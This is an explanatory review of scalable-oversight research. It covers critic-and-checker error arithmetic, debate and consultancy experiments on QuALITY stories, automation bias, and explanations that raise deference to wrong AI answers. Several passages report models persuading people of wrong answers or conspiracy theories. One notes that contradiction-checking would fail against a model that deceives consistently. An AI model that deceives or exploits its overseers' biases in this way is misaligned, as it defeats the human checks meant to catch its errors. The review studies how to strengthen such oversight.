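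Now suppose the checker upholds 90% of valid critiques and 20% of false objections, rejects an answer if its objection is upheld, and accepts all the others. On average, the checker rejects

(12 × 0.9) + (4 × 0.2) = 11.6 wrong answers

and

24 × 0.2 = 4.8 right answers.

Of the 16.4 answers the checker now rejects, 11.6 are wrong, so an upheld objection means a 71% chance that the answer is wrong. The checker accepts the other 83.6 answers, of which 8.4 are wrong, so the error rate among accepted answers has fallen from 20% to about 10%. Nearly half of the remaining errors are the four wrong answers to which the critic never objected, and a better checker could not have caught those by reading critiques.

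The next table changes the checker and then the critic. A "discerning" checker upholds 90% of valid critiques and 20% of false objections, as before. The other checkers can't tell valid critiques from false objections, so they uphold the same share of each.

| Critic | Checker | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Chance a rejected answer is wrong | Errors among accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
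| Original | Discerning | 11.6 | 4.8 | 71% | 10% |
| Original | Upholds 41% of all objections | 6.6 | 9.8 | 40% | 16% |
| Original | Upholds 90% of all objections | 14.4 | 21.6 | 40% | 9% |
| Objects to 80% of right answers too | Discerning | 11.6 | 12.8 | 48% | 11% |
| Objects to 80% of right answers too | Upholds 30.5% of all objections | 4.9 | 19.5 | 20% | 20% |

In the second row, the checker upholds as many objections as the discerning checker but chooses them without regard to validity. An answer whose objection is upheld then has a 40% chance of being wrong, the same as an answer with any objection, so reading the reasons has added nothing. The critic's verdicts still reduce errors among accepted answers a little, to 16%, because this critic objects more often to wrong answers than to right ones.

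The third row shows why persuasion and a low error rate are both poor measures by themselves. With a checker that rarely rejects an objection, the share of objections upheld rises from 41% to 90%, and errors among accepted answers fall to 9%, slightly lower than with the discerning checker. But this checker also discards 21.6 right answers instead of 4.8.

In the last two rows, the critic objects to 80% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones, so its verdict doesn't help tell them apart. A checker who can distinguish valid critiques from false objections still cuts the error rate from 20% to 11%, because the valid critiques identify real errors. If the checker can't make that distinction, the error rate stays at 20%.

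The example assumes that the checker is equally good at dismissing false objections whether the answer is right or wrong. The Python650 results suggest that this may be too optimistic, since people often missed bad reasoning that led to the right verdict. If the checker upheld a false objection to a wrong answer, the figures in the table would improve even though the checker hadn't found the real error.

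### Rare errors and rare correct answers

The benefit also depends on the proportion of answers that are wrong. If only one answer in 100 were wrong, the original critic and the discerning checker would together reject an average of 0.58 wrong answers and 5.94 right ones, so only about 9% of the answers they rejected would be wrong. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) reports this problem at MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for education. Once serious failures became rare there, even a 1% false-alarm rate produced more alarms than analysts could usefully review.

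A test with many planted errors can make objections look more trustworthy than they will be in use. Testers can correct for this by reporting objection rates separately for right and wrong answers, so that others can apply the proportion of errors they expect.

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) reports an audit of 606 flagged instances in answers about heart disease. Of these, 284 were real errors, 235 were mistakes by the verifier, and 87 came from differences between sources or between versions of the guidelines. Items flagged by all four arms of the study were real errors 56% of the time, compared with 26% for items flagged by only one.

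In research, correct answers may be the rare ones. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, worked out how many accepted answers an expert must read for each correct one:

1 + (1 − p)(1 − c) ÷ (p(1 − f)),

where p is the share of answers that are correct, c is the share of wrong answers that the system rejects, and f is the share of correct answers that it rejects by mistake. The discerning checker in the example has c = 0.58 and f = 0.06. If only 5% of answers were correct, an expert would have to read about 9.5 for each correct one, instead of 20 without any filter. The price is that the expert never sees 6% of the correct answers, which could include an important discovery.

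Nie and colleagues also tested whether judging an alleged error is easier than judging a whole solution. They had gpt-oss-120b do both on research-level mathematics and measured how well its scores separated correct solutions from incorrect ones, and real errors from false ones. On this measure, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the model got 0.68 for whole solutions and 0.90 for alleged errors. The comparison isn't exact, because some alleged errors may have been easy to dismiss, but it supports the idea that a specific objection makes checking easier.

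Their system, OSVerify, has one component search each part of a solution for errors and another decide whether each alleged error is real and serious. When they allowed it to reject at most 5% of the correct solutions on the same research-level test, it rejected 58% of the wrong ones. A vote among repeated verdicts on the whole solution rejected 36%. However, the researchers set the rejection cutoff using the known answers, and with new research someone would have to estimate it from a sample that experts had already checked.

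## Helping people check answers about texts they have not fully read

A critic can agree with experts' notes and still be of little use if readers can't tell its valid critiques from its false ones. Much of the evidence on this comes from experiments with stories and articles. Researchers can establish the right answers because a careful reader can settle most questions about a passage, and they can make the questions hard by limiting how much of the passage people read. The main experiments date from 2022 to 2024 and used models much weaker than current ones.

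### Eight suggested critiques

Saunders and colleagues asked labellers to list every flaw they could find in a summary of some aspect of a passage. The passages ran to roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words, longer than those the critic had trained on. Labellers could see the whole passage but were told to read only as much as they needed, with no time limit.

Each question came with three summaries:

- one by the model that also served as the critic;
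- an honest one by a labeller;
- a misleading one by the same labeller, with a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot.

Six labellers who had not seen the passage before each reviewed one summary, so that each summary had one reviewer with help and one without. The help was eight critiques from the model, minus any duplicates. They were sorted by the model's own helpfulness score, which was shown beside each one. A labeller could copy a critique into the list with one click and then edit it.

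Labellers with help listed about 50% more flaws and took only slightly longer. They found at least one flaw in 78% of the model's summaries, compared with 54% for labellers without help, and gave the summaries an average rating of 4.9 out of 7 instead of 5.6. Most of the additional flaws were minor, and most were omissions, but labellers with help also found more major and critical flaws.

Labellers edited only 15.3% of the critiques they adopted. Perhaps the critiques needed little editing, or perhaps the labellers accepted them without much thought.

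### Flaws that only their authors knew

The rise from 54% to 78% is ambiguous in the same way. The critiques may have helped labellers notice real flaws, or labellers may have accepted false objections to sound summaries. We can't tell the two explanations apart from these figures because nobody had an independent list of the flaws in the model's summaries.

The misleading summaries did have such a list. Each author had tried to write something clearly wrong that would take readers a long time to refute, for example by contradicting a detail deep in the passage or leaving out an important one. The author also wrote down the critique that a careful reader should make. After the experiment, the authors judged whether other labellers had found the hidden flaw and whether each of their critiques was valid.

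| Misleading summaries | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Labeller found the hidden flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Share of critiques that the author judged valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

The first row bears directly on the verification problem. A labeller can't score there by accepting a persuasive but false objection, because the summary contains a real flaw and the summary's writer knows what it is. The improvement of 18 percentage points is about two and a half times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The share of valid critiques barely changed, so the extra critiques were not mostly false.

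The share of critiques that were invalid stayed about the same, but their number rose because there were more critiques overall. Dividing the number of valid critiques by their share gives about 0.85 critiques per summary without help and 1.35 with it, of which about 0.23 and 0.39 were invalid. These invalid critiques could not make the overall verdict wrong here, because every misleading summary was flawed. On a sound summary, a single invalid critique would have been enough to make the verdict wrong.

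The test with hidden flaws shows that critiques help people find real errors, but it doesn't measure how often critiques wrongly object to correct answers. It also relies on the authors' judgment of critiques they had not expected, and labellers with this help still missed more than half of the hidden flaws.

The task was also fairly easy. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) says that people need only about ten minutes to evaluate a summary. Labellers who doubted a critique could resolve the doubt by looking at the passage. The critic had also learned to imitate critiques written by the same group of labellers, which limited what it could add.

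### Arguments for a right answer and a wrong one

Other researchers gave people reasons for competing answers. They used QuALITY, which was also the source of the stories in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. QuALITY is a collection of hard multiple-choice questions about long passages, mostly science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. For each question, the researchers kept the right answer and one tempting wrong answer, so a random guess had a 50% chance of being right.

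In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 writers to read the stories and argue for one answer or the other. Each argument was limited to 500 characters and came with one to three short excerpts from the story. Writers earned a bonus whenever a reader chose the answer they had argued for, and the bonus was five times as large if that answer was wrong, since wrong answers are harder to defend.

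The readers were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds for each question. They could look at the story the whole time, and clicking on an excerpt took them to its place in the text. Their accuracy varied with how the researchers had picked the wrong answer:

- 62.5% to 70.2% with the story alone;
- 72.3% to 74.0% with the story and excerpts;
- 67.7% to 71.7% with the story, excerpts and arguments.

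The excerpts helped, but the arguments added nothing and may have done slight harm. In a later survey, nearly a quarter of the workers who replied said they had come to mistrust the arguments and ignored them.

One possible reason was that the two arguments did not respond to each other. The same team tested replies in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). Sixteen readers, chosen for their accuracy in a pilot, had up to five minutes for each judgment and could decline to answer. With the story and excerpts, they chose the right answer 74.8% of the time and the wrong one 17.1% of the time. The figures were 72.8% and 20.4% with arguments as well, and 72.2% and 20.7% after the replies. None of these differences was statistically significant.

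One question from this experiment shows the difficulty readers faced. In the story, a machine is carrying human captives through space, and the question asks for the alien ship's main concern. The right answer is to deliver the passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer replaces the masters with bounty hunters. Both writers quoted the same lines, in which the machine says its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged. The writer defending the wrong answer added that bounty hunters typically make this demand. The reply was that the story never mentions bounty hunters.

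That reply is a valid critique, but no excerpt can prove it, because the reader has to check the whole story to confirm that it contains no bounty hunters.

### Debates about a hidden story

In the next experiments, the people judging the answers never saw the story. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited 19 people, most of them from New York University's debate team, as debaters and judges. Two debaters read the story and argued for different answers. They could quote from it, and the software highlighted any words that matched the text exactly. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop.

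The researchers compared debate with *consultancy*, in which the judge talks to only one expert, the consultant. The consultant must argue for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time. The judge knows this but doesn't know whether the answer in the present case is wrong. Consultants could write and quote twice as much per round as a single debater, so judges could see the same amount of material in both settings.

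Judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. When a consultant argued for the wrong answer, judges accepted it 40% of the time.

Judges also reported how confident they were. Their score was

log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability they gave the right answer and t is the number of times they asked for another round. A judge who says "50%" at the start and stops gets −1. A judge who gives the right answer only 5% gets about −4.3, so confident mistakes are costly. The average was −0.89 for debates and −1.24 for consultancies. By this measure, judges would have done better to declare themselves undecided at once than to consult a single expert. The charge for extra rounds accounts for part of the shortfall.

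The researchers repeated both versions with GPT-4 in place of the human experts and found no significant difference in judges' accuracy, which was 78% in debates and 80% in consultancies. GPT-4 was poor at defending wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer, but only 74% when it argued for the right one.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got a clearer result with a stronger model, GPT-4 Turbo. They generated 16 versions of each argument and kept the one that a model rated most persuasive. A tool marked whether each quotation matched the story. Twenty-one people judged 47 questions. They were right 88% of the time after a debate and 78% after a consultancy. On a separate set of questions, people who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time.

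The table sets these experiments side by side.

| Experiment | What judges saw of the story | No arguments | One adviser | Arguments for both answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, single arguments | All of it, for 90 seconds | 72–74%, with excerpts | Not tested | 68–72% |
| Parrish and colleagues, with replies | All of it, for five minutes | 75%, with excerpts | Not tested | 72% |
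| Michael and colleagues, human experts | Quotations only | Not tested | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | Quotations only | Not tested | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo | Quotations only | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest, because the experiments made different comparisons. Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments help people who already have the story and some well-chosen excerpts. The later experiments tested whether two advocates are better than one for people who have neither. A judge who can't open the story learns something from almost any honest quotation, whereas a reader with the story has to decide whether reading an argument is a better use of time than reading the story.

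Michael and colleagues suggest two further reasons for their better result: their judges could ask questions, and their debaters always had to expect another reply. The evidence that questions help is weak. Khan and colleagues found the same accuracy whether or not judges could question the debaters.

### What a quotation can settle

In both kinds of experiment, people seem to have relied more on the evidence than on the reasoning around it. Excerpts helped readers in the 2022 study, but arguments did not. In a survey by Khan and colleagues, 81% of their judges said they based their decisions mostly on quotations. The researchers also varied what the experts could submit to a GPT-4 Turbo judge. It was most accurate with only quotations, less accurate with quotations and arguments, and least accurate with only arguments. Free prose helped the side defending the wrong answer more than the side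 defending the right one.

A single quotation can show that a claim about a text is wrong. If a summary says that the captain died, but he speaks on the last page of the story, quoting that line shows the error, and software can confirm that the line is in the story. Khan and colleagues think their results depend on verified quotations. Without them, the expert defending a wrong answer could invent a story in which it was right, and the judge would have no way to find out.

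But the software confirms only that the quoted words are in the text, not that they support the objection. A critic who wrongly called the quiet king inactive could quote the narrator, who hasn't "really seen him give anyone orders". The next sentence shows that the king does whatever needs doing, but a checker who saw only the quotation wouldn't know that.

Withheld evidence of this kind caused most of the mistakes in consultancies. Michael and colleagues traced 52% of them to the judge failing to get key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer, and Khan and colleagues traced 74% of theirs to the same cause. Judges were less accurate in consultancies than in debates even though human consultants revealed more new text per round than the two debaters did together, an average of 402 characters compared with 362.

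An opponent has a reason to quote the sentence that follows a debater's quotation, and also lets the judge check claims about what a text leaves out. If one debater says that the story never mentions bounty hunters, the other can refute the claim by quoting a single line that does. When no such line appears, the judge has some reason to believe the claim. This works only if the opponent is competent. When judges chose the wrong answer, the most common cause was that the debater defending the right answer had missed or misused the best evidence.

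Two later experiments on fact-checking also suggest that showing people evidence works better than showing them commentary. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) found that people trusted an AI assistant more appropriately when it showed them only search results and evidence. They relied on it too much when it also showed its explanation, confidence and verdict. Saunders and colleagues had displayed the model's scores beside its critiques, which may have had a similar effect.

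*Show me the evidence* (2026) tested explanations that extracted the relevant parts of the evidence and described how each part related to the verdict. People who read these explanations followed wrong advice no more often than people who read none. Earlier studies, by contrast, had found that free-standing summaries could mislead. The paper warns that evidence taken out of context could still be highly persuasive.

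### Advisers who must defend wrong answers

Debate's advantage over consultancy depends partly on how often the consultant is wrong. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) calls consultancy a weak baseline because few people would keep an adviser who was wrong half the time. Michael and colleagues chose consultancy deliberately as a worst case for training on human approval.

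A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Judges were right 74% of the time with human consultants overall and 60% of the time when the consultant defended the wrong answer. If the two cases were equally common, they were right about 88% of the time when the consultant defended the right one. Now suppose the consultant was right nine times out of ten and judges otherwise behaved as before. Their accuracy would be

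(0.9 × 88%) + (0.1 × 60%) ≈ 85%,

which is about the same as in the debates. The better average would hide the fact that judges still accepted four in ten of the wrong answers. They might accept even more if they learned to trust the adviser.

Skill also affects the two methods differently. With an AI judge, Khan and colleagues found that selecting more persuasive arguments made debates more accurate and consultancies less accurate. Being more persuasive helped debaters most when they argued for the right answer and consultants most when they argued for the wrong one. Michael and colleagues found a similar pattern with human judges, who were more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies when skilled people argued instead of GPT-4, though these differences could be due to chance.

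### One objection without a reply

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy. A checker who reads a single critique and can't look at the text is in that position too. The 2022 critic had to object even to perfect summaries, so whenever the answer was right, it acted as a consultant defending the wrong side. A critic that can decline to object does this less often, but when it makes a mistake, the checker sees no opposing view.

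*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring how much a lone objection helps. In its experiment, 68 people judged whether claims about COVID-19 were true, discussed them with GPT-4o, which had sources to cite, and then judged them again. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate and changed from 61.4% to 60.0% after a discussion with a single adviser, which again defended the wrong side about half the time.

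In 223 of the sessions with one adviser, the adviser argued against the person's first judgment. If that judgment is treated as the answer under review, the adviser's case is an objection to it:

- When the first judgment was wrong, people abandoned it 74.7% of the time.
- When the first judgment was right, people abandoned it 50.7% of the time.

The ratio of these two figures is about 1.5. If one answer in five is wrong, then by the rule for updating odds, learning that an objection has persuaded someone raises the chance of an error only from 20% to about 27%. Half of the people who had been right changed their minds, even though the objections came with citations and people could ask questions about them.

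*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested people with a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. The questions concerned unfamiliar scientific and technical developments, and the debaters had no hidden text to quote from. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate. With a single adviser, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within chance. This is modest support for debate, because the groups started at different levels and 57.6% is not far above guessing. The study found no evidence that a stronger model makes one-sided advice more useful.

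These figures probably understate what a good critic can do, because the advisers had to argue for whichever side they were assigned. A critic that objects mainly when it has found an error would produce fewer false objections. People using it to check answers would also do better if they had the passage, as the labellers did in 2022, because they could read the sentence after the quotation.

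## Keeping people from deferring to the model

In most of the single-adviser experiments, the adviser defended a wrong answer half the time, so judges who knew this had good reason to be suspicious. A model in ordinary use is right far more often, which gives people a reason to stop checking it.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, describe two biases that add to the problem. Automation bias is the tendency to assume a machine's answer is correct and pay too little attention to information against it. Confirmation bias is the more general tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Together they can lead a person to accept the model's answer and then treat everything else as support for it. *Show me the evidence* gives the example of a doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis from an AI system without comparing it with the patient's symptoms.

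These biases are hardest to notice when the model is usually right. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time. A checker who accepts everything is then also right 95% of the time. Another checker rejects half of the wrong answers but also one in twenty of the right ones, and so is right

(95% × 0.95) + (5% × 0.5) ≈ 93%

of the time. The second checker has the lower score, although the first catches no errors at all. Experiments therefore need to report how people do when the model is wrong, as well as their overall accuracy.

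### Talking to an unreliable model

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) found that people could get surprisingly good answers from an unreliable model just by talking to it. The study used a design called sandwiching, in which the model knows more about a task than the participants but less than experts. The participants try to reach expert level with the model's help, and the experts' answers are used only for scoring.

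One task used multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects. The other used the QuALITY stories, with five minutes for each question. Participants could ask the model anything and restart the conversation whenever they liked.

| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts or careful readers (earlier estimates) | 90% | 94% |

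People using the model scored higher than the model alone and higher than they did unaided. But the figures come from only four people per task, after Bowman and colleagues removed one person from each task whose unaided score was far above the others'. Participants also learned the right answer after each question, and in real oversight nobody could tell them that.

The model also made people more confident, and sometimes overconfident. On the exam questions, average confidence rose from 54% to 80%. When the group's combined confidence reached its maximum of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time. Bowman and colleagues saw participants accept plausible-sounding false claims that they couldn't check.

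### Answer if you know, otherwise defer

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts to find out where the gain had come from. On the exam questions, conversations that ended in a right answer averaged 4.5 messages from the participant, compared with 5.6 for those that ended in a wrong one, and accuracy was highest when people sent no messages. If people had exposed the model's mistakes by questioning it, longer conversations might have led to better answers instead. The same pattern appeared when Bowman and colleagues repeated the experiment with a stronger model.

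Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have followed a simple strategy: answer the question if they knew the answer, and otherwise defer to the model. An invented example shows how much this strategy could achieve. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 of 100 four-option questions and guesses on the rest, for a score of about 55. The model gets 60% right, whether or not the person knows the answer. If the person defers on the other 60 questions, the team scores

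40 + (60 × 0.6) = 76.

That is close to the 75% in the experiment, but the person has accepted all 24 of the model's mistakes on the questions they didn't know.

The gain shrinks as the model improves, and it reaches zero once the model correctly answers every question the person can. With a model that answers 95% of questions correctly, the same strategy gets 97%, only two points more than the model alone.

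The transcripts don't prove that people used this strategy. Participants probably talked longer about questions they found hard, and hard questions produce more wrong answers however carefully people check. The strategy also can't explain the gain on the story questions, where participants had no prior knowledge and conversation length made no significant difference. On those questions, they often asked the model for a quotation and looked it up in the story.

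### Arguments for both answers

Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment with questions that few participants could answer from their own knowledge. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, and each had two possible answers. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), a longer version of the paper, each of 192 online workers answered four questions, first alone and then after questioning GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 had answered exactly three of each worker's four questions correctly when asked directly beforehand. Half of the workers also read two arguments from the model before questioning it, one for each answer.

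People were right 55% of the time before talking to the model. Afterwards, accuracy was 69% for those who had only talked to it and 73% for those who had also read both arguments. The model alone scored 75%. People who only talked to it did significantly worse than if they had copied its first answer, while those who also read the arguments did not differ significantly from the model. The arguments showed no overall benefit in the planned tests.

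The questions that the model got wrong are more informative about oversight. Each of the 192 people had one such question, and 72 of them (38%) answered it correctly. In 20 of those 72 cases, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, people had caught the model contradicting itself, pieced the right answer together from its replies, or both, so questioning overcame about one in five of the model's errors (40 of 192).

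People who had read both arguments did better on these questions than people who had not, and Recchia and colleagues found no matching drop in performance on the questions the model got right. They had not planned this comparison, so it needs to be repeated in a new study. They also warn that looking for contradictions would not work against a model that is consistently wrong or good at deceiving people.

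### Research that raised confidence in wrong answers

The first experiment gave people a median of seven minutes per question and no outside sources. For the second, Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers, paid them $17.50 per question, and gave them 48 questions in similar subjects over several weeks. For each question, a freelancer went through three stages:

1. They estimated the probability of each answer without help.
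2. They read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then revised the estimate.
3. They researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI, and gave a final estimate.

The freelancers knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. Its actual accuracy was 75%. Half of them also received guidance from GPT-4 on which questions to research to check its answer. For example, one task was to choose the better Lojban translation of a sentence about crying at a funeral. GPT-4's choice depended on the meanings of two Lojban words, and GPT-4 suggested looking them up.

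The guidance did not help. Freelancers who received it were right 73% of the time, and those who didn't were right 74% of the time. The two groups also did not differ significantly in their final confidence in the right answer or in how much that confidence grew. In the first wave of 67 people, the group with guidance did worse on all three measures. The difference disappeared in a second wave of 39, who earned a bonus for correct answers. Ten more people who did the research without seeing any AI answer also averaged 73%. Two of them scored higher than all 106 people in the main experiment, but a group of ten is too small to show that seeing the answer did harm.

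People became more confident in GPT-4's answer after reading it, and more confident still after researching it, even when the answer was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones. Their notes suggest that they came to trust wrong answers because they often took a lack of contradicting evidence as confirmation. One freelancer who had accepted a wrong answer wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer."

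Finding nothing against an answer is some evidence for it, but how much depends on how likely the search was to expose an error. Suppose a person gives the answer a 75% chance of being right, and 20 minutes of research would expose a wrong answer one time in five. A search that finds nothing should raise the estimate to

0.75 ÷ (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.8) ≈ 79%.

A search that exposes the error should lower confidence in the answer to nearly zero, so average confidence across all the wrong answers should fall, in this case to about 63%. In the experiment it rose, probably because people read too much into unsuccessful searches or into facts that supported only part of the answer. However, GPT-4 was wrong on only twelve of the questions, and misleading sources may have contributed to the rise.

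Weak guidance may also explain the result. Experts judged that only 39% of the suggestions for those twelve questions were likely to lead a non-expert toward the right answer. Recchia and colleagues also point out that they tested only simple methods, on two-option questions, with non-experts. Their results are weak evidence about longer debates or expert checkers. But they knew of no published test in which an oversight method had helped people more than plain advice from a leading model that chose its own answer.

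### Explanations that persuade when they are wrong

Researchers had already found that explanations can increase deference. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared how well a language model's explanations and passages found by a search engine helped 80 online workers check factual claims. The workers relied too much on wrong explanations. Si and colleagues concluded that explanations may not be a reliable substitute for reading the passages.

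More recent studies mostly agree. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people more likely to accept answers, including wrong ones. People accepted fewer wrong answers when they noticed an inconsistency in the explanation. Links to sources led them to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones.

Making an explanation more persuasive doesn't seem to help. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that explanations increased people's reliance on an AI system's predictions without making their decisions more accurate. Persuasive explanations also made decisions slower.

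A model can persuade people of either side of a question. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for it or against it. The model could both raise and lower belief, and arguing for the truth gave it no consistent advantage. People trusted AI more after it had argued for the conspiracy theory. However, large changes of mind were more common when the model argued against the theory, and later corrections reversed the effect of the false arguments.

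*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) is a clear exception. It tested people on questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. With only the AI's answer, people agreed with it 62.5% of the time when it was right and recovered from its mistakes 27.5% of the time. Explanations from a language model raised these figures to 89.2% and 47.5%, and overall accuracy rose from 48.5% to 72.5%. People still failed to recover from more than half of the AI's mistakes. LSAT questions test reasoning about material printed in the question, so readers may have been able to check each step of the explanation, which a freelancer reading about surgery could not do.

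### Showing the evidence without the verdict

In a fact-checking experiment, Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured which parts of an AI assistant's output help people and which mislead them. Participants judged whether single sentences from a chatbot's responses were accurate. The assistant searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim, gave a verdict and stated its confidence. The researchers compared giving participants no help with nine ways of presenting this material, using a separate group of about 72 people for each.

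They focused on the 280 sentences the assistant was least confident about. Only 60.5% of its verdicts on these were correct. The table shows how often people judged the sentences correctly.

| What people saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When the AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than without help |
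| The same, with reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | Significantly worse than without help |
| A full case for each verdict | About the same as without help | About the same as without help |

The reasoning and verdict helped most when they were right and did harm when they were wrong, so they brought no significant overall gain. Quotations alone gave a smaller benefit but did no measurable harm. One reason may be that when an assistant finds the right passage but draws the wrong conclusion from it, a reader who sees only the passage can still draw a better one. The two opposing cases made no difference, perhaps because people ignored them. They were twice as long as any other form of help, and the researchers had not trained the model to argue both sides.

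Jain and colleagues also combined people and the assistant by using the assistant's verdict when it was confident and otherwise asking people who had seen the quotations. This raised accuracy on all 1,918 sentences to 91.3%, from 87.7% for the assistant alone. But they chose the confidence cutoff using the same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

The benefit of the quotations did not last. By a later round, people's unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quotations then made no significant difference on the uncertain sentences, and showing the full output with verdict and confidence lowered accuracy. A presentation that helps new checkers may therefore need to change as they gain experience.

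A critique always includes a verdict, because it is a claim that the answer contains an error. But a critic could first show the checker two conflicting lines of a proof and ask whether they are compatible, and only then give its verdict. None of these experiments tested this approach.

### Two suggestions, or one's own answer first

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried another way to keep people from fixing on a single answer. They showed people the two most likely answers according to GPT-5 mini, each with a short explanation. The whole study had more than 420 participants and covered tasks from science questions to spotting deception.

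On 122 questions that the model was unsure about, the two suggestions raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%. Most of the gain came from questions the model had answered correctly, where people's accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points. Where the model was wrong, their accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could be due to chance. People also tended to stick with the first suggestion and discount the second, even when it was right.

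Recchia and colleagues had found the opposite, that arguments for both answers helped most when the model was wrong. The number of possible answers may explain the difference. When a question has only two options, one of the arguments always supports the right answer, but on an open question both of the model's suggestions can be wrong. A critic could approximate the two-option case by pairing each objection with the best defence of the answer.

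Xu and colleagues also found that people had little room to improve on the model. Across the larger set of questions, people were right and the model was wrong on only 8.9%. The model's confidence was a poor guide for identifying these questions, and on the deception tasks it was no help at all. The participants were not experts, and experts might have caught more of the model's errors.

Another approach is to have people commit to an answer before they see the model's. Bowman and colleagues cite Bansal and colleagues' finding that teams of people and AI did worse when the AI gave its answer and reasons first. One participant in the 2022 experiment asked the model for specific facts before asking about the question itself, to avoid being "primed into believing false answers".

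Having people judge for themselves first also has limits. According to *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026), which reviews earlier studies, methods that force people to think for themselves reduce over-reliance without making reliance more appropriate. People accept fewer wrong answers but may also reject more right ones. In Recchia and colleagues' study, the freelancers all gave their own estimate before seeing GPT-4's answer, but they still became more confident in its mistakes. A first judgment is a weak safeguard if the person knows little about the subject.

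### Debates that allow for human error

Since no presentation removes these mistakes, some researchers have designed protocols that account for them. In a post for the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), Geoffrey Irving considers debates that end in questions to people. Asking several people the same question helps if their mistakes are random, but not if they share a bias, because they will all give the same wrong answer.

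Irving assumes that people's mistakes are limited in number but that nobody knows where they are:

chance that people are wrong about a question drawn from μ ≤ ε,

where μ is some distribution of questions and ε is a small fraction. One debater defends a claim and the other attacks it. The attacker may pick a set of questions that makes up at most a fraction ε of the distribution and replace people's answers to them with any others. In theory, the defender can then win only with an argument that would survive that many human errors, wherever they fall.

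Suppose a debate depends on 100 human judgments and the attacker can change five of them. As in prover-estimator debate, a proof that needs all 100 to be favourable will fail. A claim that needs only a majority will survive if 66 are favourable, because at least 61 will still be favourable after the attack.

The hard part is choosing μ. People might be reliable on the questions they normally encounter, but trained debaters could steer toward strange questions that people usually get wrong. A reader of the post also objected that if μ covers all possible questions, only a tiny fraction of them matter to any one debate, so the attacker could replace every relevant answer and defeat even a true claim.

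Another reader asked how anyone could measure ε without knowing the right answers. One reply was to have larger teams of experts spend more time on a sample of questions and compare their answers. Another was to raise ε until the debates stop producing useful work, then lower it slightly. This method sets ε by what is practical and doesn't establish that the chosen value is safe.

### Counting the checker's mistakes

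*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* applies a similar idea to one person checking one model's answer. The person makes a series of small checks, rejects the answer at the first failure, and accepts it after enough successes. The number required depends on two bounds:

- q is the highest chance that a wrong answer passes a check that the person carries out correctly.
- c is the lowest chance that the person carries out the check correctly.

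In the worst case, a wrong answer passes every check that the person gets wrong. Its chance of passing one check is then at most 1 − c(1 − q), and its chance of passing n checks is at most

[1 − c(1 − q)]ⁿ.

A right answer can also fail, because the person may make a mistake or the model may not supply what the check needs. If a is the lowest chance that the model responds adequately, a right answer passes all n checks with a chance of at least (a × c)ⁿ. Adding checks therefore makes wrong answers less likely to pass, but it also lowers this minimum chance for right answers.

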